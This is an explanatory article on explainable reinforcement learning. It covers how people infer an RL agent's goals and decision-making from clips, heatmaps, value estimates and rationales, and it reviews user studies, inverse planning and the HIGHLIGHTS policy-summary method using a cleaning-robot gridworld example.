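# Visual and textual cues for understanding reinforcement learning agents: what users can infer and where inference fails

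## Reinforcement learning agents and the cues people are shown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers have applied it to video games, board games and robot control. In most current agents, a neural network chooses the actions, and it has too many parameters for anyone to find the reason for a choice by inspecting them. People who build, test or work beside these agents want to know why they act as they do. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the research field that tries to help them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes the field's aim as making agents' decisions understandable over whole sequences of actions.

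Most explanations of reinforcement learning agents show users only indirect evidence of how an agent decides. This evidence may be a clip of the agent's behaviour, a heatmap over its input, an estimate of future reward, or a sentence about its choice. Each is a cue from which the user has to infer how the agent makes decisions. The understanding they form, which may be right or wrong, is their mental model of the agent.

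### How an agent learns to choose

A cleaning robot in a small room will serve to introduce the terms. The room has two rows of five squares.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | empty | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Bottom row | robot | vase | dirt | empty | exit |

The robot moves one square at a time. It earns +0.5 for reaching the dirt, -1.0 for running into the vase and breaking it, and +1.0 for reaching the exit, where the run ends. Every other move earns nothing.

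A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole, and whether the dirt is still there. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. From the starting square, the robot can only go up or right because walls block the other two directions. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action, and the reward function is the rule, written by the robot's maker, that assigns those numbers. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish.

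The agent tries to maximise its return, meaning the sum of its rewards over time, and it usually discounts rewards that come later. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ for the one after, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9. If the robot goes right, it breaks the vase on its first move, reaches the dirt on its second and the exit on its fourth, for a return of -1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 1.0, or about 0.18. If it goes up and around the vase, it reaches the dirt on its fourth move and the exit on its sixth, for 0.729 × 0.5 + 0.590 × 1.0, or about 0.95.

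Those two totals are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple policy for an agent that has learned good Q-values, which is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Under this policy, the robot goes up.

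A real agent starts without these numbers and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, summarises, the agent corrects its estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. If every estimate begins at zero and α is 0.1, the first broken vase moves the value of "right" from 0 to -0.1. Over many runs, the rewards for the dirt and the exit also feed back into that estimate, and it settles near 0.18. A table can hold all the estimates for a room this small. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, and other methods train the policy directly and may never compute a separate value for each action. In all of these methods,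 the penalty changes numbers but training doesn't produce an explicit rule such as "avoid vases", so anyone who wants a reason for the agent's behavior has to infer one.

### Four kinds of cue

For the robot on its starting square, a clip would be a few seconds of video of it moving up, right twice, down onto the dirt, then right twice to the exit. The clip might show this run or an earlier one that began in a similar state. A heatmap, which researchers call a saliency map, would be a picture of the room with colour over the squares that most affect the robot's choice, perhaps bright on the vase and faint elsewhere.

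A value estimate can be as short as "up 0.95, right 0.18". A technique called reward decomposition can also break each number into its sources. The 0.18 for going right is the sum of +0.45 from the dirt, -1.00 from the vase and +0.73 from the exit. The last kind of cue is a sentence. "The robot will move up" only describes the action, while "The robot will move up to avoid the vase" adds a rationale. The system that writes this rationale may share no computation with the system that moves the robot.

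Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, showed the same participants all four kinds of cue, using agents that play the arcade game Ms. Pacman. The clip came from a similar moment in the agent's training. The value cue described, in words and a figure, the agent's expected rewards at each of the next 40 time steps. The saliency map and the sentence dealt only with the next action. The cues therefore differ in how much of the agent's future they cover as well as in medium, so we should not attribute any difference in their success to medium alone.

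### What a viewer may try to infer

People ask different questions about the same clip or heatmap. Five come up repeatedly in the research, and each needs its own ground truth, the fact an experimenter checks answers against.

| What the viewer infers | Example for the robot | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it go up or right? | The action that the policy returns for this state |
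| Information used | Does the vase affect the choice? | Whether the choice changes when someone removes the vase and alters nothing else |
| Goal | Is it cleaning, or only leaving? | The reward function in training |
| Strengths and faults | In which rooms will it break a vase? | Its record over many runs in varied rooms |
| What it has learned | Does it avoid vases yet? | The same tests on copies saved at different stages of training |

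A person's prediction of an agent's next action is the easiest inference to check. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) notes that an experimenter need only sample the policy in a set of states. But the action may be easy to guess, an explanation that mentions it reveals the answer, and one correct prediction is weak evidence that a person understands an agent that acts for a long time. To test whether people understand what information an agent uses, the paper proposes asking them which change to the state would make the agent act differently. Checking a proposed change is simple, but finding the smallest change that works can take a great deal of computation.

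Goals have a firm ground truth because the experimenters write the reward functions. Towers and colleagues trained one Ms. Pacman agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible, and then asked users which of the four they were looking at. However, the reward function only determines what training rewarded, and an agent may have learned a habit that happened to earn as much reward in the training rooms. Ground truth is even harder to establish for sub-goals, such as "get past the vase first". Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers might have to label sub-goals by hand.

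On strengths and faults, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning (2019)* tested whether short visual summaries helped 82 participants understand what different agents could and could not do. *GANterfactual-RL (2023)* asked people which of two Pacman agents they would choose to play for them, given what they wanted to achieve. What an agent has learned is the least settled of the five. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues showed 43 people videos from the beginning, middle and end of training. One of the two tasks, cleaning up dirt without breaking furniture, was close to the robot's. They asked open questions and sorted the 832 resulting statements into themes. The results show what people infer, but don't establish how much of it is correct.

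### Why behaviour over time is harder to read

An image classifier gives one answer for each picture. The picture contains everything in the input that led to the answer, and the training data include a correct label to compare it with. Milani and colleagues observe that many XRL methods treat an agent's decisions the same way, with the state as the picture and the action as the label, so they explain single actions in their immediate context and leave out long-term behaviour.

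The robot's first move takes it to an empty square that earns nothing, and the rewards that make the move worthwhile arrive on the fourth and sixth moves. A second robot that earns nothing for dirt, but has the same vase penalty and exit reward, also goes up and then right twice, so a viewer who sees only three moves of each cannot tell them apart. The fourth move distinguishes them only if a well-trained robot passes the dirt by, which shows that it earns no reward for dirt. A robot that steps onto the dirt might be earning reward for it, or might have taken that square by chance, because both routes to the exit take six moves.

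Gyevnar and Towers note that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person who reviewed an explanation for each action would have hundreds to read and might still miss the larger purpose. There is also usually no labelled correct action for each state. Towers and colleagues link this to the field's reliance on next-action prediction. They think that reliance leaves a gap, because training optimises reward over a whole run.

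### Faithful cues and plausible ones

An explanation can convince most people and still be wrong about what drove the robot's choice. Suppose the sentence beside the robot reads "moves up to avoid the vase", but every training room had a vase immediately to the robot's right. A policy that always starts by going up would have earned exactly as much as one that responds to vases, and the network may have learned the simpler policy. If so, the robot still goes up when the vase is removed, for a return of 0.95, even though going straight along the bottom row would now earn about 1.18.

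In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An interpretation can have either property without the other. They write about language-processing models, but the distinction applies to any cue. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying interpretation for the model's real reasons.

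People cannot tell whether a cue is faithful just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the interpretation. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter, and one check is to erase the parts marked as important and see whether the decision changes. They also recommend assessing how faithful an interpretation is for a given model, task or range of inputs instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, because an interpretation simplifies the model and so will fail somewhere.

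Users' success with an explanation does not prove that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking maps and perform better, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answers. The robot's sentence has the same defect. Anyone who believes it will correctly predict "up" in every training room and will fail only when the vase is gone.

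How much it matters that a cue reflects the agent's actual reasons depends on what the cue is for. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, allows that a designer who wants to build trust might in some cases prefer a convincing explanation to the true cause. Milani and colleagues warn against this because such trust has no basis in how the agent decides. For someone looking for faults in an agent, only the second position is tenable, because a false reason leads them to look in the wrong place.

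Even a faithful cue may fall short of an explanation. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Drawing on extensive research in philosophy and psychology, he argues that such questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. He uses the term "causal attribution" for extracting and displaying causes, which still leaves the viewer to work out which cause answers the question. The answer to "Why up rather than right?" is the vase penalty. The clip never shows the robot going right. The heatmap may mark the vase but doesn't show whether the robot is avoiding it or heading for it. The two Q-values alone allow a comparison of the actions but don't show why the values differ. Reward decomposition comes closest to answering the question, provided the viewer knows how to read it.

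### How a user study works

A user study shows people cues and measures how they interpret them. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed.

The simplest design compares people who receive a cue with a control group that does not. In *GANterfactual-RL*, one group saw only game states, while two also saw counterfactual explanations, which are altered states where the agent would act differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) divided 124 participants among four treatments to compare saliency maps and reward bars with a control. The control group matters because people arrive with expectations. Many people asked about the cleaning robot would answer "up" without a cue because they would not walk into a vase themselves.

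Chance level is the score expected from pure guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. Even when compared with chance, a single person's score is weak evidence of understanding. On four such questions, about one guesser in four gets two or more right, so researchers need many answers to tell understanding from luck.

An objective task has a correct answer that comes from the agent, such as its next action or its training goal, although Qing and colleagues class user prediction as subjective because it relies on human responses. A self-rating records the participant's opinion, often on a five-point scale. *ReShap (2026)* used both, asking people to work out an agent's action from a readable version of its policy and, separately, to rate how much they trusted agents in paired clips. In *CausalXRL (2026)*, participants rated whether explanations in the form of causal diagrams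 "helped you understand" what the agents were doing, and one type of diagram averaged 4.63. That rating is good evidence that people liked the diagrams, but an objective task would be needed to test whether they could say anything true about the agents.

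## How viewers reason from behaviour to goals and knowledge

Someone who has watched one run of the cleaning robot must extrapolate to predict the next. There are two main accounts of how people do this. In inverse planning, the viewer infers a goal that would make the behaviour sensible and predicts what an agent with that goal would do. In imitation, the viewer expects the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar state seen so far, without inferring a goal.

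The accounts lead to different predictions if someone removes the vase. A viewer who has inferred that the robot seeks the dirt and the exit but avoids vases will expect it to go straight along the bottom row. A viewer who relies on imitation will expect it to go up again if the room still looks similar enough. Either viewer may be right, because the robot may have learned to respond to the vase or only to start by going up.

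### Working backwards to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the first account into a mathematical model. They begin with a principle of rationality, which is the expectation that agents pursue their goals about as efficiently as their beliefs allow. A planner starts from a goal and works out actions. The viewer starts from the actions and asks which goal would have produced them. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) states for a single action and which also holds for longer behaviour:

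P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), the prior, is how likely the viewer thought the goal was before watching. P(behaviour | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if the agent had that goal. The viewer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose a viewer is considering two possible goals, "clean" for the original robot and "exit" for the earlier variant that gets no reward for dirt. Both robots start by going up. If the viewer gives that move a likelihood of 0.9 under each goal, multiplying each prior by its likelihood leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so the move doesn't help the viewer tell which goal is right.

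Suppose the exit is now in the top right corner and the robot has reached the square above the dirt. A robot that only wants to leave needs two more moves to the right, or four if it first steps down onto the dirt. A viewer might assign the step down a likelihood of 0.7 under "clean" and 0.1 under "exit".

| Prior for "clean" | Product for "clean" | Product for "exit" | Belief in "clean" afterwards |
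|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.16 = 0.44 |

Two people can therefore watch the same step, reason correctly and still disagree about the robot's goal. A second step of the same strength, in a different room, would bring the sceptical viewer's probability to about 0.84. Rewatching the first clip would not change the probability, because it adds no evidence. Viewers' priors come from ordinary life, and Towers and colleagues found that people watching Ms. Pacman leaned towards sensible goals.

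The likelihood also depends on how competent the viewer takes the agent to be. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), use a common formula for it:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′))

Here R is the reward function the viewer has in mind, the Q-values follow from R, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in the state. α sets how reliably the viewer expects the agent to pick the best action. On the robot's starting square, where "up" is worth 0.95 and "right" 0.18, an α of 1 gives "up" a probability of about 68% and an α of 5 gives it about 98%. A viewer who assumes a high α treats every step as strong evidence about the agent's goal, and so will take a blunder as a sign of a strange goal, while a viewer who assumes a low α will see it as a slip.

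Baker and colleagues tested their model with animations of an agent moving through simple mazes towards objects. In three experiments, people judged the agent's goal as it moved, judged it in retrospect, and predicted what the agent would do next. The researchers compared several versions of the model, including one in which goals could change along the way and one that allowed subgoals. They wanted to cover cases such as a woman who stops in the street and runs back, perhaps because she has changed her mind or just finished an errand. The results supported the view that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, with a concept of a goal that varies with the setting. Baker and colleagues limit this conclusion to their simplified displays.

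In harder tasks, people seem to consider fewer possibilities than a full inverse planning model covers. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) compared the full model with a version biased towards plans that are easy to predict. The biased version correlated better with participants' judgements, and the full model grew less accurate as the task became more complex. This is a problem for viewers of reinforcement learning agents, which can find efficient routes that a person would not think of. A viewer who never considers such a route will find the behaviour unlikely under the agent's true goal and treat it as evidence against that goal.

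An observer can infer an agent's goal even when the agent fails to reach it. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that treats the observed agent as a planner with limited foresight, which plans a little, acts and then plans again. The program inferred goals accurately even from runs with failures and backtracking. But during training, many agents also pick an action at random now and then to see what reward follows, and a viewer may mistake such a move for poor foresight or an unusual goal.

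### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning methods recover a reward function from behaviour. Choudhury and colleagues point out that demonstrations often fit more than one reward function, because several can lead to the same optimal behaviour.

The robot's first room shows how wide the range can be. Going right is worth 1.18 minus the penalty for the vase, and going up is worth 0.95, so any penalty above about 0.22 sends the robot up. A viewer watching a clip of this room cannot distinguish a penalty of 0.25 from a penalty of 100. With the vase penalty back at 1.0, the reward for the dirt could be anything from just above 0 to about 5 without changing the robot's path. Doubling every reward also leaves the path unchanged, because it doubles every Q-value and the best action stays the same.

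*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) calls this range the behavioural equivalence class of a policy, which is the set of all reward functions under which that policy is optimal. Each choice a viewer sees narrows the set by adding an inequality, since the return from the chosen action must be at least as high as the return from every alternative. The threshold of 0.22 comes from one such inequality. Clips from other rooms narrow the range further, but no number of clips can rule out doubling all the rewards.

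The ambiguity matters only when the remaining reward functions predict different actions, as they can in a new room. If the only route to the exit runs through a vase, a robot with a penalty of 0.25 breaks it and leaves, while a robot with a penalty of 100 never leaves. A viewer who concluded "it avoids vases" from the first clip cannot tell which will happen. Bayesian methods handle the ambiguity by keeping a probability for each reward function. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Lage and colleagues use, picks one by a fixed mathematical principle.

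### Which account fits people better

Algorithms that select clips for a policy summary often assume that viewers will interpret the clips in a particular way. Lage and colleagues asked what happens when that assumption is wrong. They wrote one program that chose examples for a viewer who infers rewards and another for a viewer who imitates, and they simulated both viewers. The reward-inferring viewer found rewards that would explain the examples, then used those rewards to plan. The imitating viewer represented states as points in a network and spread the known actions from each shown state to others in proportion to their similarity.

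The simulations used three settings. The first was a 9 × 9 grid of coloured tiles, in which each of five colours carried a different reward from -100 to 100. The second was a small Pac-Man board with one pellet and one ghost. The third was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent chose which of two drugs to give based on six blood measurements. Imitation predicted the agent's actions better on the Pac-Man board and in the HIV simulator, while reward inference did better on the coloured grid. In almost every case, a simulated reader did best with examples chosen for the method it used, and usually did much worse with mismatched ones. There were two exceptions. In one Pac-Man comparison, the reward-inferring reader did about as well with either kind of summary. In one HIV comparison, a mismatched summary led to few correct predictions, but the resulting policy still earned nearly as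 much reward.

The researchers then recruited 147 people online for the grid and the HIV task. Each person saw one summary for one task and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their average scores with those of the simulated readers on the same nine states. Chance level was 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 on the grid.

| Task | Summary chosen for | Simulated imitation | Simulated reward inference | People |
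|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV treatment | Reward inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Coloured grid | Reward inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the summary chosen for imitation. Their explanations of how they decided fit this result, since 78% described matching new patients to similar ones in the summary and only one person described anything like inferring what the treatment was for. In the grid task, 27% gave answers that suggested reward inference, such as heading for blue squares, and 15% described imitation. The remaining answers were too vague to classify.

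Lage and colleagues found that the type of summary made no difference on the grid, even among people who reported inferring rewards. One group's gains cancelling another's losses therefore cannot fully explain the result. Some participants also used features that the agent did not. One thought it was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by tile colour.

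People who described reward inference on the grid scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.27 for those who described imitation. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, and people who worked out the agent's goal may have been paying closer attention, so reward inference may not have caused the higher scores.

The study shows that people's reasoning depends on the task, but no participant did both tasks, so we don't know how readily one person changes method. Lage and colleagues suspect that familiarity matters. They had also expected the HIV task to discourage reward inference because its dynamics are harder to understand. To predict actions from a goal, a viewer has to know what each action leads to. The result of a step to the left is easy to see, but few people know how a disguised drug will change six blood measurements. The displays also differed, with the whole grid visible in one task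 and separate bar charts in the other.

### Expecting plans from agents that do not plan

A viewer who correctly infers an agent's goal can still be wrong about how the agent pursues it. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes planning from habit in terms taken from reinforcement learning. A planning, or model-based, system keeps a model of how the world responds to actions and searches through it before choosing. A habitual, or model-free, system stores each action's past value and doesn't look ahead. Q-learning is model-free, so if someone takes the vase away and the robot has no sensor that registers the change, its stored value for "right" stays at 0.18. The robot will keep moving up until it happens to try the other route, and even then its estimate will improve only gradually.

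Gershman and colleagues tested whether people expect habits in others. They showed 264 participants a map on which a commuter took the shortest available route home, either twice or eight times, before a new shortcut opened. Of those who saw two trips, 94% predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who saw eight. For comparison, the researchers cite work on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened later.

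Participants did know about habits. When they learned that the commuter had kept to the old route, 43% of the two-trip group and 57% of the eight-trip group mentioned habit or routine in explaining why. In a second experiment, the researchers told 51 people that the commuter might have formed a habit. Even when he had commuted for 20 days, participants on average put the chance that he would keep to his old route below 50%. Gershman and colleagues conclude that people assume rational planning too readily, although repetition weakens this assumption. The commuter was a person, so the experiments cannot show how far viewers extend the assumption to software. Viewers who do extend it will be wrong about a Q-learning agent whenever its surroundings change in a way it has not experienced.

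### What people infer about an agent that is still learning

Hilpert and colleagues ran two studies in which people watched agents in training, whereas the studies so far concern agents with settled behaviour. In the first, nine people watched a Q-learning agent learn to cross a frozen lake on a small grid and said aloud what they thought was happening. Of their 264 statements, 127 fell under four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. People who saw the training in short clips made about three times as many statements as people who saw it in one long video.

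In the second study, 34 people completed a questionnaire about the cleaning robot and a robot arm learning to push a box of medication across a table. After each of six clips, they answered an open question on each theme, which gave 816 responses. Many responses contained more than one idea, so the researchers divided them into 1,105 statements and grouped them. The 832 statements mentioned earlier are the total reported for both studies in a shorter conference abstract.

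| Theme | What people attributed to the agent, with the number of statements |
|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task (276), doing it well, such as quickly or safely (55), learning about its surroundings (13), no goal (4) |
| Knowledge | Its surroundings (89), what the task is (86), how to do it (78), a lack of knowledge (43) |
| Decisions | Expected outcomes (90), past experience (65), undirected or random choice (49), no decisions (28) |
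| Learning | Feedback (81), exploring (59), reasoning (27), no learning (12) |

The questionnaire named each theme, so its counts cannot show that people think in these terms unprompted. The interviews are better evidence of that, although they included a question about what was going on in the agent's "brain". Before watching the clips, questionnaire participants read an introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of the robot's objectives and rewards, so many of the 276 statements about completing the task may repeat that description. Hilpert and colleagues also report no measure of agreement between independent coders.

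The goals that participants inferred without being told are more informative. In the interviews, one inferred goal was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward function did not include safety. A questionnaire participant thought the arm was trying to place the medication safely for the patient, but the arm earned reward for reducing the distance to the target and a large bonus for delivery.

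An agent may look careful because accidents reduce its reward, but it then avoids accidents only to the extent that doing so increases its reward. Imagine an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that earns 1 for reaching the exit and nothing for an accident that ends the run. A shortcut that saves two moves multiplies the discounted value of reaching the exit by 1/0.81, so the agent does better to take it as long as the risk of an accident is below 19%. A viewer who believes that safety is the agent's goal would not expect it to take that risk.

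Hilpert and colleagues also suspect that people credit agents with too much deliberation. One participant described the cleaning robot as calculating the right path, and another thought it had divided the room into four quadrants to learn where the obstacles were. Q-learning does not plan a path or divide up a room in this way. At least some of the 90 statements about expected outcomes are correct, because Q-values estimate future reward and guide the agent's choice, but the agent does not work through possible futures before it moves. When participants explained how the agent learns, they made 140 statements about feedback and exploration and 27 about reasoning, so most people gave a broadly correct account, perhaps with help from the introduction they had read.

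Participants also rated, in percent, how much they thought the agent had learned. Their average ratings rose from clip to clip and closely tracked the agents' cumulative reward, the researchers' measure of actual progress. People rated the cleaning robot ahead early on and the arm ahead later, which matched the reward curves. Viewers can evidently see when an agent is performing better. But cumulative reward doesn't reflect changes in Q-values that haven't yet altered the agent's actions, so the comparison can't show whether people notice learning before it improves performance.

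### A signal for learning that viewers cannot see

That hidden learning is the target of Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*. They went back to the 816 questionnaire responses and identified three ways in which people misread a learning agent:

- They take exploration for random behaviour and conclude that the agent has no goal or is not learning.
- They overlook gradual improvement and expect results too soon, so a new mistake looks like lost knowledge and a success looks like an accident.
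- They decide that the agent has its subgoals in the wrong order, for example that it cares so much about avoiding furniture that it gets stuck.

Such misreadings matter most when the viewer is also teaching the agent. A teacher who thinks a failing robot has learned nothing may tell it to try something else just as its estimates are starting to improve.

The proposed remedy is a number called Insight, which the robot would display as it learns. It comes from the temporal-difference error, δ, which is the part in square brackets in the Q-learning update. This error is the gap between what the agent expected from an action and what it now estimates after seeing the result. Insight is the average size of the last N errors, ignoring their signs:

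Insight(t) = [|δ(t−1)| + |δ(t−2)| + … + |δ(t−N)|] / N

Ignoring the error's sign lets a bad surprise count as much as a good one, since the agent learns from both. Averaging makes the signal last for several moves, so a person has time to notice it. Suppose N is 5, every estimate starts at zero, and the robot breaks a vase after four uneventful moves. The error is -1.0 and Insight is 0.2. With the same learning rate as before, the estimate moves to -0.1, so the same accident next time produces an error of -0.9 and an Insight of 0.18, if nothing else has changed.

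Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens simulated the Insight signal for a cleaning robot on an 8 × 8 grid with two patches of dirt and the same three rewards as in the small room. They ran 300 episodes of Q-learning with each of five random seeds. Early in training, Insight rose after every reward or penalty. Later, once the robot followed a fixed, successful route, the peak moved back from the exit towards the start as the value of the exit spread to earlier squares. High peaks appeared in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot visibly began to collect more reward. After its reward levelled off around step 2,500, Insight continued in shrinking waves. In this simulation, Insight reflected learning that a viewer could not have seen in the robot's behaviour.

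Vases produced by far the highest average signal, and their signal stayed high after it had faded almost everywhere else. The researchers compare this to trauma, though not literally. It results from the update rule. The robot learns to avoid vases after a few accidents, long before its estimate for hitting one is accurate, so each rare accident later in training still produces a large error.

The size of the error doesn't always show how much the agent is learning. If the reward for the dirt varied at random between 0 and 1, an agent that had correctly learned the average of 0.5 would still be off by 0.25 on a typical visit, and Insight would stay high even though the agent had nothing left to learn. A single number also doesn't identify which subgoal the agent has learned about, so it offers little help with the third misreading. It is unclear how common the basic mistake is, since only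 12 statements in the questionnaire explicitly denied that the agent was learning, and some of those may have been correct for the clip.

The researchers have not yet tested Insight with people. They analysed existing responses and ran simulations, leaving future experiments to test whether teachers understand the signal or teach better with it. They labelled the signal with a human feeling, the "aha" moment, because people interpret feelings easily, but they acknowledge that users may think the robot more sentient or capable than it is. A fair test would therefore include questions about how viewers think the robot makes decisions as well as whether they think it is learning, because the label could correct their beliefs about the robot's progress and also lead them to credit it with human-like thought.

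## Clips and summaries of an agent's behaviour

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which behaviour people watched. Anyone judging a working agent must also choose, because agents produce far more footage than a person can view. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A viewer would learn little from the recording and might stop paying attention before the car did anything difficult. The paper proposes a policy summary, a small set of clips that a program picks from many runs.

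### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm looks for moments when a lot depends on the agent's choice. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A driver's choice between two city turns has low importance if both lead to similar arrival times, but deciding whether to leave a motorway has high importance because missing the exit can cause a long delay.

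The cleaning robot passes through the following four states on its way around the vase. The Q-values use the same rewards and discount factor as before, and the importance figures are calculated from the unrounded Q-values.

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the dirt square, just after cleaning it | Right: 0.90 | Left, into the vase: -0.27 | 1.17 |
| Above the vase | Right: 1.18 | Down, onto the vase: 0.18 | 1.00 |
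| Starting square | Up: 0.95 | Right, into the vase: 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Above the dirt | Down, onto the dirt: 1.31 | Left or right: 1.06 | 0.25 |

The top state ranks first because the robot could turn back into a vase it has already avoided, a mistake it is unlikely to make. Amir and Amir acknowledge that when many actions are available, the agent may never consider the worst one, and they suggest trying other measures, such as the variance of the Q-values. The square above the dirt ranks last, although it is the only one of the four states where the robot's choice affects whether it earns reward for cleaning.

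HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent runs, calculating the importance of each state as the agent reaches it. In Amir and Amir's experiments, it ran 50 simulated games with a budget of five clips. While the summary has fewer than five clips, any state can enter. After that, a new state replaces the least important one in the summary only if it is more important. Each clip covers 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, so viewers can see how the situation arose and what followed.

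To prevent overlapping clips, the program skips the 50 states after each one it selects. A more important state 20 moves later therefore cannot enter the summary, and it also falls outside the clip.

The most important moments in a game may look alike, so the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, rather than the least important. Suppose a two-clip summary contains the robot's starting square and the square above the dirt, and the robot then reaches the square above the vase. The basic algorithm would discard the dirt clip because its importance is only 0.25. If the similarity measure groups the starting square with the square above the vase because both are next to the vase, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would replace the starting square and keep the dirt clip. Someone has to define the similarity measure for each task.

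### What the selection leaves out

Importance depends on the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot finishes training with an estimate of 0.5 for both "up" and "right" on its starting square. The importance of that state is zero, so the summary will show other states instead. If the robot chooses between the two actions at random, it will break the vase in half its runs, but a viewer may never see this unless the starting square happens to appear in the footage around another moment.

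Amir and Amir recognise that poorly trained agents may miss states that people would consider important. As one remedy, they propose combining importance values from several agents. For example, averaging the faulty robot's zero with a well-trained robot's 0.78 would give the starting square an importance of 0.39. If the square above the dirt scored 0.25 for both robots, the starting square would rank above it.

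Even with accurate Q-values, a summary of critical moments is a poor sample of ordinary behaviour. Suppose the robot cleans 1,000 rooms and only ten contain a vase. The five clips may all come from those ten rooms, and a viewer who assumed they were typical would greatly overestimate how often the robot encounters a vase.

The clips are also a poor guide to how often the agent fails. If the robot breaks one vase in ten, five independent clips of it passing a vase have a 59% chance of showing no breakage. If they do show one, the apparent failure rate is at least 20%. Amir and Amir found that participants sometimes justified their judgements by citing specific events, so they recommend that summaries also include how likely each situation is.

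### Do summaries help people judge agents?

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three Ms. Pacman agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and earned a bonus for picking the better one to play on their behalf.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS, clips sampled at random, and clips from the start of play, which is what they would see if they watched until time ran out. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips. They were 2.4 times as high as with random clips, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 70%. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents.

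The opening clips were particularly misleading for the pair with the largest difference in skill. Participants often described the best agent as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game. So unedited footage can also mislead people if it all comes from one stage of a run.

A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic algorithm. Participants often mentioned a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent. The two versions did not differ significantly on the easier pairs. People did better with basic HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary do not know what it leaves out.

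These results show that summaries help people compare agents' skill. A participant could choose correctly by noticing which agent got caught, without understanding how either one made decisions.

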